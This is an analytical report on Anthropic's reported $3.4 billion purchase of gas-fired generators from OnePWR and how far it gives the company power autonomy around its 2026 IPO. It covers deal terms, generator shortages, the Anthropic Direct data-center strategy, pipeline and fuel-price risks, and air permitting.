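# Anthropic's $3.4 billion gas generator purchase: power autonomy and the company's IPO

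## What Anthropic bought and what Fortune said about it

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, agreed in late September 2026 to pay $3.4 billion for gas-fired generators with a combined capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, according to the Financial Times. In a November 10 article in the business magazine Fortune, Joshua Hong presented the generators as a way for Anthropic to secure "power autonomy" before its stock market listing. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, after the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) of all time.

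The purchase comes as Anthropic changes how it gets its computing. Worland (2026), in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO*, notes that Anthropic has so far mostly leased data centers built by Amazon, Google and other companies. Before going public, it set out a plan to shift toward data centers dedicated to its own use. A company that fills whole buildings with AI chips it leases has to care much more about where its power comes from than one that rents finished computing capacity, which can leave the electricity to the data center's owner.

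### Power for a data center

A gigawatt is a billion watts. It measures how fast a plant can produce electricity or how fast a site draws it. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas plants that developers plan to build specifically for data centers, and says that would be enough for 65 percent of US homes. At that ratio, 1.7 gigawatts would serve about one US home in 160. The 1.7 gigawatts is presumably nameplate capacity, the generators' maximum rated output. Dependable output is lower, since some machines will be down for maintenance or held in reserve.

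Most large users take their power from the public grid. This requires a grid connection, meaning the utility's approval and the physical link, which can take a long time to get. *Powering Data Centers* (2025), a guide for developers by the law firm Orrick, describes transmission delays that reach about a decade in some jurisdictions. The alternatives it lists are generating power on site, building "islanded" sites with no link to the grid, and moving to a region with spare capacity.

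On-site generation means making electricity at the data center. This power is usually "behind the meter", on the customer's side of the utility's meter, so it never passes through the public grid. Lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher use the two terms interchangeably. *On-site Power for Data Centers Series* (Garbien, Pogue and colleagues, 2025) lists natural gas, solar, batteries and fuel cells as the usual equipment, alone or in combination. A site with its own generators may still have a grid connection or be waiting for one.

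### The terms of the deal

The seller was OnePWR Solutions, a power developer in San Antonio, Texas. According to the Financial Times, as reported in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), OnePWR ordered the generators about two years ago from Caterpillar, the US maker of engines and heavy machinery, but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic at first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, but instead took over the orders and the installation work. It did not buy OnePWR, and none of OnePWR's staff moved to Anthropic.

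It is a little unclear what the installation part of the purchase includes. Hong refers to the engineering and construction "capabilities" needed to install the equipment, while Chang (2026), in *Anthropic buys US$3.4B in generators for AI data centers*, refers to services. If no staff moved, the capability presumably consists of contracts, either with OnePWR or with outside builders, but the press accounts don't specify this. They also give a single price for everything. Dividing $3.4 billion by 1.7 gigawatts gives $2,000 per kilowatt of capacity, which includes the machines and an unknown amount of engineering and construction.

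According to 凤凰网's *AI缺电有多严重？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report, the generators will arrive in stages over the next two years, starting in the near term. Because OnePWR ordered early, Anthropic avoids much of the current wait for new equipment. Near-term deliveries are plausible because OnePWR Solutions (2026) said in February 2026 that it had more than 400 megawatts (0.4 gigawatts) of equipment in stock and ready to install, and expected more than 800 megawatts more over the following 24 months. If that stock went to Anthropic, part of what it bought was already built. The February figures add up to about 1.2 gigawatts, half a gigawatt less than the reported deal. Both totals can be right, since the February figures are minimums and cover a limited period. OnePWR may have had later deliveries on order, or have ordered more after February.

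Press accounts also disagree on what kind of machine this is. Chang and Hong both call them "heavy-duty" generators. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*, refers to turbines, but the article calls the purchase "gas-fired generators". The manufacturer's name doesn't settle the question, because Caterpillar makes both turbines and generators driven by piston engines. Piston engines are certainly used on this scale, since SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI data centers, describes an OpenAI campus in Texas with more than five hundred of them.

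The location is also undisclosed. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's own flagship campus in Texas will have more than 1.5 gigawatts of off-grid generation, and that Anthropic has separately signed for 300 to 500 megawatts of small gas-engine generators from Enchanted Rock. The OnePWR order is therefore one of several gas arrangements. No published account links it to the Texas campus, although OnePWR is a Texas supplier and the order's 1.7 gigawatts is close to the campus's planned generation. The generators could as easily go to several sites.

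### Who vouches for it

Public knowledge of the deal comes from two sources that cover different parts of it. The first is a short, on-the-record notice published in late September by Piper Sandler, the investment bank that advised OnePWR. According to Hong, the notice said that OnePWR had sold its power generation platform to a "frontier AI lab" for $3.4 billion. It does not name the buyer, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) also points out.

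The Financial Times reported the name on November 8, along with the history of the order, the abandoned plan to buy electricity and the detail about staff. Stan notes that the newspaper cited one person with knowledge of the deal for the 1.7-gigawatt capacity. Other outlets followed within a day or two, but they mostly repeat the same report, so they don't corroborate that figure. Stan says outright that The Next Web had not confirmed the deal independently.

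Anthropic and OnePWR declined to comment to the Financial Times and did not immediately respond to Bloomberg or Fortune. Neither company appears to have publicly confirmed the deal since.

The price and the seller are about as certain as they can be without seeing the contract. Anthropic was very likely the buyer, because the newspaper's account matches the bank's notice on seller, price and month, and few companies fit the description of a frontier AI lab with $3.4 billion to spend on generators. The capacity is the least certain of the main facts, so any estimate of how much computing the generators could power is also uncertain.

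### The IPO

Anthropic had already started the process of going public when it signed the generator deal. On June 1 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, or S-1, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A company files this document before it sells shares to the public. The cover of the public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated October 26. (Hong mistakenly dates the filing to September.) That version left the price blank. An amendment of November 10, the day of Fortune's article, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.

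On the same day ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026) reported that the company was valuing itself at about $1.3 trillion, the figure Fortune also used. It does not come from the 825 million shares alone. Those were only the part on sale, worth $64.35 billion at the top of the range. A valuation multiplies the price by all the shares in existence, and the answer depends on which ones count. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) worked through the amendment, whose cover states no valuation:

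- The 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the offering come to $1.02 trillion at $78.
- Adding employees' stock options and share awards brings the count to 15.93 billion, or $1.24 trillion at the same price.

Strategic partners such as Google and Nvidia had also agreed to buy $26 billion of stock at the IPO price. If Bot Mutiny's count leaves out those shares, adding them brings the total to about $1.27 trillion, close to the reported figure. But Bot Mutiny also cites a guide by the firm Secfi that gives $1.3 trillion at the bottom of the range and $1.45 trillion at the top, so outlets evidently did not all count the same shares.

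On November 18, Anthropic set its share price at $83, above the range it had proposed, for a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), citing Axios, calls this valuation "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued. Worland puts the money raised at around $81 billion, or about 980 million shares at $83 each. The jump in valuation from $1.3 trillion to $1.5 trillion overstates how far the price moved in those eight days. The valuation rose 15 percent, while the final price was 6 percent above the top of the range. Differences in how shares were counted probably explain part of the gap.

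### Fortune's reading

The claim about autonomy is strongest in the parts of the article that most people see. The headline of *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) continues "to secure AI autonomy ahead of planned IPO", and the summary presents "power autonomy" as something Anthropic had already secured. A subheading further down, "Looking for more autonomy", is much more modest. The summary also makes a stronger claim about the deal's size. Stan reports that the Financial Times called it the biggest *known* single purchase of its kind by an AI company, but Fortune's summary omits "known".

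Hong relies on the Financial Times and the Piper Sandler notice for details of the deal, and on the amended S-1 to support the autonomy reading. In the S-1, Anthropic disclosed that it has contracted to pay about $900.9 billion for computing and infrastructure through purchase commitments and leases. (Stan, working from the previous week's amendment, gives $895 billion.) It expects to spend $451.6 billion of this before 2030, and most of the rest runs through 2045. Hong takes the commitments as a sign that the company wants to secure computing capacity of its own. The $3.4 billion generator purchase is less than 0.4 percent of the total.

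Hong then describes a strategy the filing calls Anthropic Direct, in which Anthropic leases chips itself and places them in dedicated data centers instead of renting both together from a cloud provider. The stated advantage is that Anthropic can commit early to data centers, which take longer to arrange than chips but account for a smaller share of the cost, and delay the larger spending on chips until it knows what it needs. Hong also cites the company's warning that transformers, turbines, generators and other electrical equipment can take years to obtain.

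All of this makes it plausible that Anthropic wanted more control over its power supply, but it doesn't show that the generators provide it. The passage on Anthropic Direct describes a way of contracting for buildings and chips that gives Anthropic independence mainly from cloud providers rather than electricity suppliers. Hong also quotes the filing on the expected rise in competition for gas and pipeline capacity, which suggests that the generators may not give Anthropic that control.

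The connection with the IPO is even looser. Hong moves from the deal to the listing with the word "Meanwhile", which is fair, because the evidence shows only that the two happened around the same time. Anthropic signed almost four months after submitting its confidential draft and about a month before the public filing, so its managers were certainly planning a listing. But a company short of electricity might have signed in the same week even without an IPO. Neither party has commented, so the motive is Fortune's inference.

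### Three kinds of autonomy

"Power autonomy" can mean at least three things for a company in Anthropic's position, and it is possible to have one without the others.

One is **control of the generating equipment**, which the reported deal most plainly changed. Whoever holds the orders can decide where the machines go and in what sequence, and can perhaps resell them. Under the original plan to buy electricity, OnePWR would have made those decisions.

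Another is **control of the date when power arrives**, meaning whether a data center can start up when its chips are ready or has to wait for a utility. Owning generators helps, but they can't produce power without a prepared site, permits, a gas supply and people to install them. Ownership isn't strictly necessary either, since a tenant can get power early from a plant that someone else owns.

The last is **control of the supply once the site is running**, which requires maintenance, affordable fuel, and some reserve capacity for when machines fail. Orrick puts the industry's reliability standard at 99.999 percent, which allows about five minutes without power a year. A company that owns every generator on its site could still depend on a single pipeline to meet that standard. EconoTimes, citing the amended filing, reports that Anthropic will pay the fuel costs itself at some of its planned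 gas-powered data centers.

Fortune's evidence is uneven across equipment, dates and supply after start-up. The deal concerns equipment, and the filing's remarks on lead times concern dates. The filing passage that Hong quotes on supply after start-up is a warning.

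## The case that the purchase gives Anthropic more control

Fortune's reading is most convincing on who controls the generators and when they will supply power. Large gas generators are hard to get in 2026, and Anthropic took over an order that was already about two years old. A rival deciding today to open a gas-powered data center in 2027 or 2028 may struggle to get equipment in time.

### The generator shortage

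Caterpillar's retail sales of power generation equipment grew 72 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Owens's *Caterpillar sales surpass $20B as generators for data centers take off* (2026). To meet demand, the company is resuming production of a 10-megawatt gas-fired piston engine that it stopped making in 2022. It is also preparing to expand its output of large piston engines and turbines, according to *Anthropic потратит $3,4 млрд на газовые генераторы для ЦОД мощностью 1,7 ГВт* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews. Caterpillar probably expects the shortage to last for some years, since it would otherwise have little reason to revive a discontinued engine. The turbine maker GE Vernova has an order backlog of $197 billion, according to another ServerNews headline, though that total presumably includes more than gas turbines.

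It is less clear how long a new customer would have to wait. The Tom's Hardware headline refers to a six-year waitlist, which is plausible for the largest turbines but looks long for piston engines. OnePWR's own order suggests a wait of two to four years, since OnePWR placed it about two years ago and the machines should arrive between now and late 2028.

VoltaGrid, which supplies on-site gas power to data centers, has a backlog of about 7.5 gigawatts through 2030, according to Converge Digest, which expects an expanded factory in Granbury, Texas, to reach about 300 megawatts a month. At that rate, the backlog would take 25 months to build, and an order the size of Anthropic's would take almost six more.

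If a new order took as long as OnePWR's, generators ordered in September 2026 would arrive between late 2028 and late 2030. Anthropic should get its generators about two years earlier because OnePWR had already waited that long.

Two years is a long time for a company that is short of computing capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute and went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Capacity rented at short notice presumably costs more than capacity under a long lease. Anthropic could equally have been short of chips or finished buildings that quarter, rather than electricity, but the loss gives an idea of what it costs to have too little capacity ready.

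Anthropic is also pressing its partners to speed up $530 billion of data center leases. Vaughan writes in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* that every server it plugs in sooner "could be wildly profitable". The commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*, puts the gain at $1.3 billion for every month early, alongside a forecast that Anthropic's fleet will pass 15 gigawatts in 2028. If that gain is for the whole fleet, the 1.7 gigawatts would account for about a ninth of it, or roughly $140 million a month. Two years at that rate comes to about $3.5 billion, so early delivery could be worth about as much to Anthropic as the generators cost. This very rough estimate assumes that buildings and chips are ready and that no other power is available.

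Anthropic's head start is worth most in the next year or two, because the shortage may ease before the last generators arrive. Caterpillar is one of several US engine makers adding production capacity for data centers, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Prompt U.S. Engine Manufacturing Buildout*. A press release in the trade magazine POWER (2026) describes a new Wyoming campus that raises the output of one generator maker, Mesa Power Solutions, to 2 gigawatts a year, more than Anthropic's entire order. Buyers who didn't order early can also still sign deals. In early December, the Houston-based supplier ERock announced an agreement to provide generators for a 486-megawatt campus (Proctor, 2026, *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus*).

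### What $2,000 per kilowatt buys

OnePWR placed its order before the recent price rises, according to ServerNews, but Anthropic did not necessarily get the generators at 2024 prices. The $3.4 billion presumably covers both the money still due to Caterpillar and a payment to OnePWR for its place in the queue. Places were scarce, and OnePWR had an investment bank to help sell its own. Neither company has disclosed the split, so OnePWR may have kept most of the benefit of the older price.

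The price comes to $2,000 per kilowatt, including any installation work in the deal. Talen Energy, a US power producer, bought 2.6 gigawatts of existing gas plants for $3.45 billion, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. That is about $1,330 per kilowatt, so Anthropic paid roughly 50 percent more per kilowatt for machines that still need a site. But Talen's plants can't practically be moved and they supply a regional grid, so buying them would not have given Anthropic any power behind the meter at a new data center.

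New plants are the closer comparison. Energy Connects' *Private Equity Wins Big by Flipping Gas Plants to Producers* quotes Brent Burnett, head of infrastructure at the investment firm Hamilton Lane, as saying that new gas-fired generation was "increasingly expensive" to develop and that this made existing plants more valuable. This implies that a new plant costs more than Talen paid, but it doesn't show whether $2,000 is cheap.

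Anthropic's final cost will also be higher than $2,000 per kilowatt. It will probably have to pay separately for gas connections and some electrical equipment, and it will need spare machines. If it kept a fifth of the generators in reserve, each usable kilowatt would cost $2,500.

Buyers will also pay a lot for access to power without a generator. Milbank (2026), a law firm that worked on the sale, reports that the data center operator Core Scientific paid about $444 million for a company with 440 megawatts of contracted grid capacity in Oklahoma. That is about $1,010 per kilowatt, and most of it seems to be for the right to draw electricity, which Core Scientific will still have to pay for. By comparison, $2,000 per kilowatt for the generators and some help installing them looks reasonable, though not a bargain.

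### Buying power compared with owning the generators

Under the original plan, Anthropic would have bought electricity from OnePWR, probably under a long contract. In this common arrangement, the supplier builds the plant and the customer's promise to pay helps finance it. In August, for example, the power company NRG Energy announced a 1.2-gigawatt gas plant in Texas backed by a 15-year contract. *The POWER Interview* (Patel, 2026) describes the plant as NRG's first "Bring Your Own Power" project.

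Under this arrangement, the customer gets power only if the supplier can pay for the equipment. If Anthropic had signed a contract for electricity and OnePWR had then failed to raise the money it needed, Anthropic would have had a claim against a small developer but no generators. By taking over the orders, Anthropic removed that risk and moved several decisions from OnePWR to itself.

| Decision | Anthropic as a buyer of power | Anthropic as owner of the orders |
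|---|---|---|
| Site | Agreed in the contract; a move needs OnePWR's consent | Anthropic chooses, within the limits of permits and gas supply |
| Timing | OnePWR schedules the work, subject to any contract deadlines | Anthropic decides which site gets the first machines |
| Resale | Anthropic could at most pass on the contract or the electricity | Anthropic can sell machines or delivery slots, if the order terms allow it |
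| Redeployment | OnePWR keeps the machines when the contract ends | Anthropic can move them to another site |

The choice of site is probably the most useful kind of control. Anthropic has signed leases for many buildings, and some will be late. An owner can send the next batch of generators to whichever building is ready, while a power buyer would have to renegotiate. This works best if the machines are piston engines, which come in small units. At 10 megawatts each, the size of the engine Caterpillar is bringing back, 1.7 gigawatts would take 170 machines, which Anthropic could divide among several campuses.

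Anthropic may use the generators as bridge power, which is on-site generation that runs a data center until its grid connection is ready. If so, owning them would let it move them to the next waiting site once the grid takes over. Resale also offers some protection if Anthropic's plans change, and the Core Scientific purchase suggests that buyers exist for power that is available soon. However, the generators' resale value depends on a shortage that new factories may relieve.

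The change of plan gives Fortune weaker evidence about Anthropic's motive. If Anthropic had wanted to own its power supply from the start, it would not have planned to buy electricity. It seems to have considered ownership because OnePWR ran short of money and the delivery dates were at risk. On this view, Anthropic mainly wanted to avoid a delay, and gained control of the equipment as a side effect.

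But Anthropic could also have protected that date by lending OnePWR the money or guaranteeing its debts. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave a similar guarantee elsewhere, covering up to $500 million of a data center landlord's contract to buy power. With OnePWR, it bought the equipment instead. Anthropic may have wanted control, or it may just have judged that lending to OnePWR was riskier than owning machines that other companies want.

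Google went further by buying the power developer Intersect for $4.75 billion, as Dallas Innovates' *TPG Rise Climate Completes $4.75B Sale of Intersect to Google* reports. The deal included the team that develops new generation alongside data centers, so Google can use that team on one project after another. Anthropic got one set of generator orders and none of OnePWR's staff, so it will have to find its next generators some other way.

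### How Anthropic Direct works

The generators make more sense as part of Anthropic Direct, the company's shift toward dedicated data centers. Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic warned in its registration statement that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first and learn about its business from its orders. By June 2026 the company had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease US data centers, according to St Louis Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*.

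From the accounts by Forlini and Global Data Center Hub, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. A partner secures the land, the power and the building, and Anthropic commits to using the site. This comes first because it takes the longest.
2. Anthropic waits before choosing the chips. Its models run on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it doesn't need to know which kind a building will hold when it signs for the space.
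3. It arranges the computing equipment 12 to 18 months before it needs it. Its equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom run for five years.
4. The chips go into the finished building, and a partner runs the site on Anthropic's behalf.

One of these partners is Fluidstack, which the registration statement lists as a provider of data center development and operations. ServerNews puts Anthropic's deal with Fluidstack at $50 billion. The first Anthropic Direct facility began operating in 2026. Forlini reports that Anthropic began signing purchase commitments and leases for the program around September 30, with $125.2 billion of rent over five years, before interest. Since one facility was already running, this was presumably a large expansion of the program.

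Anthropic commits to buildings early because it has run short before. According to Global Data Center Hub, the company said in the filing that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute and that it had underestimated its needs. If a company expects to underestimate again, it makes sense to secure plenty of the items that take a long time to obtain and leave the expensive ones until later.

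Generators are slow to arrive. If they take two to four years and chips take 12 to 18 months, a company that ordered both on the same day would have chips without power for six months to three years. Ordering generators first avoids this, and it doesn't tie Anthropic to any type of chip, because a generator can power all of them. OnePWR's order suited Anthropic's schedule well, because the remaining deliveries run to about late 2028 and Anthropic's signed leases begin between 2026 and 2028.

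The purchase also goes beyond Anthropic Direct as the filing describes it, in which the partners secure the power. Here Anthropic has taken over part of that job, possibly because the generators were the part most likely to cause delays. Anthropic also signed the deal within days of the first big round of Anthropic Direct commitments. This is the best evidence that the generators belong to a wider plan to control more of the supply chain, although neither Anthropic nor OnePWR has said so.

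### Rented buildings and undelivered machines

Anthropic still rents almost all of its infrastructure. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, and at the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub. The generator deal is worth about seven times that half-year's capital spending, so it is a departure from how Anthropic normally operates. It may be an early sign of a change, because Anthropic expects capital spending and lease obligations to make up more of its investment in computing.

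Several different landlords and lenders are behind those leases. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that the Australian financial group Macquarie and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, will own and fund new US data centers that Anthropic rents. In Kentucky, Anthropic has a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a campus of the data center company TeraWulf, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. Anthropic even leases some of its chips from a separate financing vehicle, which bought them from Google with about $35 billion of debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

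Anthropic's generators will therefore probably stand on land owned by someone else, next to a building Anthropic doesn't own. Anthropic may need the landlord's agreement to move them in or out, and if the building is late, the generators will sit idle. Where the landlord already supplies the power, Anthropic may not need them. The generators give Anthropic freedom to choose a site, but only among places where it is responsible for the electricity.

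Much also has to happen before the order becomes a working plant. Even if Anthropic got all the equipment OnePWR had in stock in February, roughly three quarters of the capacity may still depend on Caterpillar's production schedule. Each site then needs permits, a gas supply, and crews to install and run the machines. ServerNews says OnePWR will help with engineering and construction, so Anthropic still relies on the company whose orders it took over.

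Transformers and other electrical equipment that Anthropic's filing lists as slow to obtain could cause just as much delay. A data center can't open until the last of these items arrives. If the transformers come in 2029, having the generators in 2027 won't make it open any sooner. The purchase removes one likely cause of delay, but the time saved depends on the next slowest item at each site.

More than a month after the deal, Anthropic still warned in its amended filing of November 2 that access to power could limit its data center expansion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal*, 2026). Companies list risks broadly before a share sale, so the warning isn't strong evidence that the generators will fall short. But it is hard to reconcile with Fortune's summary, which presents the power problem as solved.

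## The case that gas brings new dependencies

Much of the case against Fortune's reading is already in the "Electrical Power and Fuel Constraints" section of Anthropic's filing. A company with its own generators relies less on an electric utility but more on gas suppliers, a pipeline company, the agency that issues its air permits and the mechanics who maintain the generators.

### What the filing warns about

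*AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026), published in the Appalachian gas trade publication Marcellus Drilling News, reports that some of Anthropic's planned data centers will run on dedicated gas plants. According to the article, Anthropic worries less about finding gas than about getting enough pipeline capacity to deliver it. EconoTimes found the same concern in the November 2 amendment, along with a warning about changes in fuel prices. The filing does not connect these warnings to OnePWR or to any particular generators, but in practice they apply to the OnePWR order because those machines will need gas wherever Anthropic puts them.

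Gas prices were already under upward pressure when Anthropic filed. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* notes that the war with Iran and bottlenecks in the Strait of Hormuz had raised demand for US gas exports. Data centers are also increasing demand for gas. The newsletter cites an estimate by the research firm Cleanview that developers have 110 gigawatts of on-site gas projects underway, up from 20 gigawatts the previous summer. Anthropic is therefore competing with other developers for fuel.

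The filing also warns that only some jurisdictions permit on-site generation. Many US states give one utility the exclusive right to sell electricity in an area, so a developer that builds a plant and sells power to the data center next door may be breaking the law. Some states have made exceptions, such as Utah's legal category for private contracts between very large customers and power producers. Owning the generators may help Anthropic, because states usually place fewer restrictions on companies that generate electricity for themselves than on those that sell it. But Anthropic rents its buildings and other companies run them, so it may not always be clear which company the power is being generated for.

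### How gas reaches a data center

Gas travels from wells through small gathering lines to a processing plant, which removes liquids and impurities. It then enters a large transmission pipeline, where compressors push it over long distances. A data center connects to this pipeline through a branch line called a lateral, and a station at the end measures the gas and lowers its pressure. The lateral needs land rights and permits, but it may be only a few miles long. Space in the main pipeline is often harder to get.

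Pipeline companies sell this space as either firm or interruptible capacity. With firm capacity, the company guarantees to carry a set volume every day, and the customer pays a monthly reservation charge whether or not it ships any gas. Interruptible capacity is whatever the firm customers leave unused. It is cheaper, but the company can withdraw it at short notice.

On many pipelines, local gas utilities hold much of the firm capacity under long contracts. They use most of it on the coldest days, when homes need heating, so interruptible customers tend to lose their supply in the same cold spells that push prices up. A factory might close for a few days, but a data center meant to run all the time needs firm capacity or a second source of power.

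Firm pipeline capacity can be scarcer than gas because a producer can drill another well fairly quickly, while a pipeline company needs years to add compressors or lay new pipe, and opponents can challenge its permits in court. In October 2026, Marcellus Drilling News reported in a headline that a federal appeals court's refusal to rehear a case had put at risk the timeline of NESE, a pipeline project meant to bring more gas to New York.

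Even firm pipeline capacity guarantees only space in the pipe. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, wells and processing plants froze, and some power plants with firm contracts still ran short of fuel. A company planning a large off-grid campus in Texas has good reason to store some fuel on site.

### Twenty years of payments

Anthropic has also accepted long-term obligations to get gas plants built. According to Global Data Center Hub, the filing describes some power and data center contracts with initial terms of 20 years and payments that rise each year. At an illustrative increase of 2 percent a year, the payment in the twentieth year would be 46 percent higher than in the first.

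The same arrangements include fuel pass-through, under which the plant's operator buys the gas and bills Anthropic for the full cost. According to Global Data Center Hub, there is no cap, so Anthropic bears all of any price increase.

Some of the payments for computing are also take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic owes them whether or not it uses the capacity. Global Data Center Hub argues that lenders would not finance power for Anthropic's data centers without such terms. That seems right for a plant with a single customer. A lender has to know that someone will pay for 20 years, and a developer the size of OnePWR couldn't cover the losses from a bad year for gas prices. Anthropic gets its power sooner by taking on these risks itself.

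These contracts are awkwardly long given how fast computing hardware changes. One power contract could span four of Anthropic's five-year equipment leases. If later chips need a different kind of building, or Anthropic needs less computing in the late 2030s, it will still owe the money.

Chip leases also give lenders more to fall back on than a gas plant does. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* reports that Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the debt behind the chips that Anthropic leases from a financing vehicle, and can take over the lease if Anthropic defaults. Another AI company would probably want the chips. Global Data Center Hub says that a gas plant built for Anthropic has no such fallback. That is probably too strong for piston engines, which a new owner could move, but it is more convincing for the foundations, the gas lateral and the firm pipeline contract, which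 have little value away from the site.

The filing doesn't tie any of these terms to the OnePWR generators. If Anthropic owns the machines, there may be no separate plant owner to pass on the fuel bill, but Anthropic will still have to buy the gas, so its exposure to gas prices is about the same. It also faces something similar to take-or-pay, since it has committed $3.4 billion to the equipment and will owe reservation charges on any firm pipeline capacity. But ownership frees it from a 20-year contract with a power seller, and it can sell the generators if it no longer needs them.

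### What 1.7 gigawatts would burn

The estimates of this exposure below assume that the generators average 80 percent of their nameplate capacity over the year. They also assume that the generators burn 8.5 million British thermal units (MMBtu, the unit in which US buyers pay for gas) per megawatt-hour, which is typical of a large modern piston engine.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
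| Electricity per year | 1.7 GW × 8,760 hours × 80% | 11.9 terawatt-hours |
| Gas per year | 11.9 million MWh × 8.5 MMBtu | about 101 million MMBtu |
| Gas per day | 101 million MMBtu ÷ 365 | about 277,000 MMBtu |
| Cost of each $1 rise in the gas price | 101 million MMBtu × $1 | about $100 million a year |
| Carbon dioxide per year | 101 million MMBtu × 53 kg | about 5.4 million tonnes |

At an assumed price of $4 per MMBtu, fuel would cost about $405 million a year. In a little over eight years, Anthropic would spend as much on gas as it paid for the generators.

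The amount of gas the generators would need helps explain why Anthropic worries about pipelines. They would use about 0.27 billion cubic feet a day, which is only about 0.3 percent of US consumption, so the country has plenty. But a large interstate pipeline carries one or two billion cubic feet a day, so a single campus with all the generators could take between an eighth and a quarter of the pipeline's gas. Dividing the generators among several sites would make each request smaller, but Anthropic would then have to negotiate with several pipeline companies.

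Better Data Center Project estimates that 80 percent of the on-site capacity serving Anthropic will be engines and simple turbines, which don't reuse their exhaust heat. A combined-cycle plant, which uses that heat to drive a second turbine, would need roughly a quarter less gas for the same electricity, but it takes longer to build and is harder to move. Anthropic and its partners have evidently accepted higher gas use to get power sooner.

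### Whether the fuel bill matters

Defenders of the purchase can reply that Anthropic can hedge its fuel costs, and that gas is cheap compared with the computing it powers.

A recent contract helps test the second point. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic will pay the cloud company Nscale $45 billion over six years for computing at a campus in West Virginia. That is about $16.3 million per megawatt per year. At $4 per MMBtu, the gas to produce one megawatt all year would cost about $300,000, or less than 2 percent of that amount. If the gas price doubled, fuel would still be under 4 percent. The price would have to reach about $22 for fuel to equal a tenth of the computing cost.

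A comparison with Anthropic's accounts gives a similar result. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Global Data Center Hub. Six months of fuel for all 1.7 gigawatts would have cost 1.2 percent of that revenue, or 2.3 percent of that spending. Anthropic will be larger when the generators are running, so the actual share could well be smaller.

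Anthropic could also hedge by buying futures contracts, which fix the price of gas for a later month. The standard US contract covers 10,000 MMBtu, so a full year's supply would take about 10,000 contracts. But contracts for delivery more than a few years ahead are thinly traded, so Anthropic couldn't cheaply fix the price for 20 years.

These contracts also follow the price at Henry Hub, a pipeline junction in Louisiana, and prices elsewhere can move very differently. In late October, spot prices in the Northeast and Appalachia jumped by as much as 58 percent despite warm weather, according to another headline in Marcellus Drilling News. A data center operator there might still have paid much more for gas, even with a perfect Henry Hub hedge.

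Still, the reply is right about price. Even a bad year for gas would be a nuisance for Anthropic rather than a threat.

A futures contract offers much less protection against a failed delivery than against a price rise, because it pays money and doesn't bring any gas to the site. At Nscale's price, each megawatt-hour supports about $1,860 of computing, more than 50 times the cost of the fuel. If the generators stopped for a day and nothing replaced them, about $61 million of computing would sit idle. Ten days without gas would cost about $600 million, as much as a year-long $6 rise in the gas price. This estimate assumes that Anthropic pays for the computing whether or not it runs, as it would under a take-or-pay contract, and leaves out lost sales.

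Anthropic can reduce this risk with firm capacity, a second pipeline, stored fuel or backup generators. These all cost money, but the calculation suggests they would be worth a lot. They would also make each site depend on more contractors and suppliers.

Generators can also fail when they have plenty of gas. Latitude Media reports that gas turbines have cracked at small projects in the UK and at the Memphis campus of xAI, an AI company now part of SpaceX. At a Vantage data center in Virginia, the on-site gas plant failed last summer, and the site ran on diesel generators for almost 24 hours. AI computing makes such failures more likely because its power demand can change by megawatts within milliseconds, which strains the equipment. Batteries can absorb some of these swings.

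Many developers also lack people who can run a power plant. Sheldon Kimber, the chief executive of Intersect, told Latitude Media that it was "absolutely absurd" how many inexperienced teams were entering the business. Google owns Intersect, so Kimber has an interest in saying this, but it is a fair worry about Anthropic. Without OnePWR's staff, Anthropic will need its own engineers or a good contractor at every site.

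### Air permits

A developer in the United States must get an air permit, usually from a state agency acting under the federal Clean Air Act, before building a gas plant. The agency looks at the plant's potential annual emissions of pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and irritate the lungs.

Engines and simple turbines generally count as a major source if together they could emit 250 US tons of any one of these pollutants a year. The threshold is much lower where the air already fails federal standards. The developer of a major source has to model the effect on local air, install the best available pollution controls and allow the public to comment. The agency has a year to decide once the application is complete. Large plants also need a separate operating permit. Smaller plants can get a simpler permit, often within months.

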